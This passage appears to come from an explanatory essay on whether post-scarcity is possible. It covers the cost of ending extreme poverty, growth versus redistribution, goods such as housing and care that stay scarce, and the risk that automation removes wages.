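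Ending extreme poverty would cost only 0.4 percent of world output, which supports this view. But Brookings finds that in most countries where extreme poverty persists, the main cause is too little growth rather than rising inequality. Those countries cannot solve the problem by sharing what they have. They need to either produce more or receive large transfers from abroad, which voters in richer countries have not been willing to fund.

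Sharing today's output cannot provide everything that people in rich countries now expect. Dividing it equally would give each person about $26,000 a year, less than a third of the American average. The total might also fall if people had less reason to work and invest. Better organization could meet basic needs without a singularity, but a high standard of living for everyone also requires growth.

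### Which kind of post-scarcity is possible?

No level of output would end all scarcity. Some goods lose their value when everyone has them, and people will always want more of one another's time than there is.

It is more plausible that most ordinary goods, including food, clothes, furniture, software and many medicines, could become nearly free if machines did the work and multiplied quickly. Housing in popular places and care from other people would not, and these already take up a large part of many budgets in rich countries. Most goods could therefore become nearly free long before most of what people spend their money on did.

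The modest kind of post-scarcity, in which everyone can meet their basic needs with very little work, is clearly possible. It requires only a few times today's output per hour of work, which ordinary growth could provide within about a century. Automation could bring it much sooner, but it could also take away the wages that most people use to buy what they need. Unless they receive money, property or services in some other way, they could be poor even in an economy a hundred times as large.
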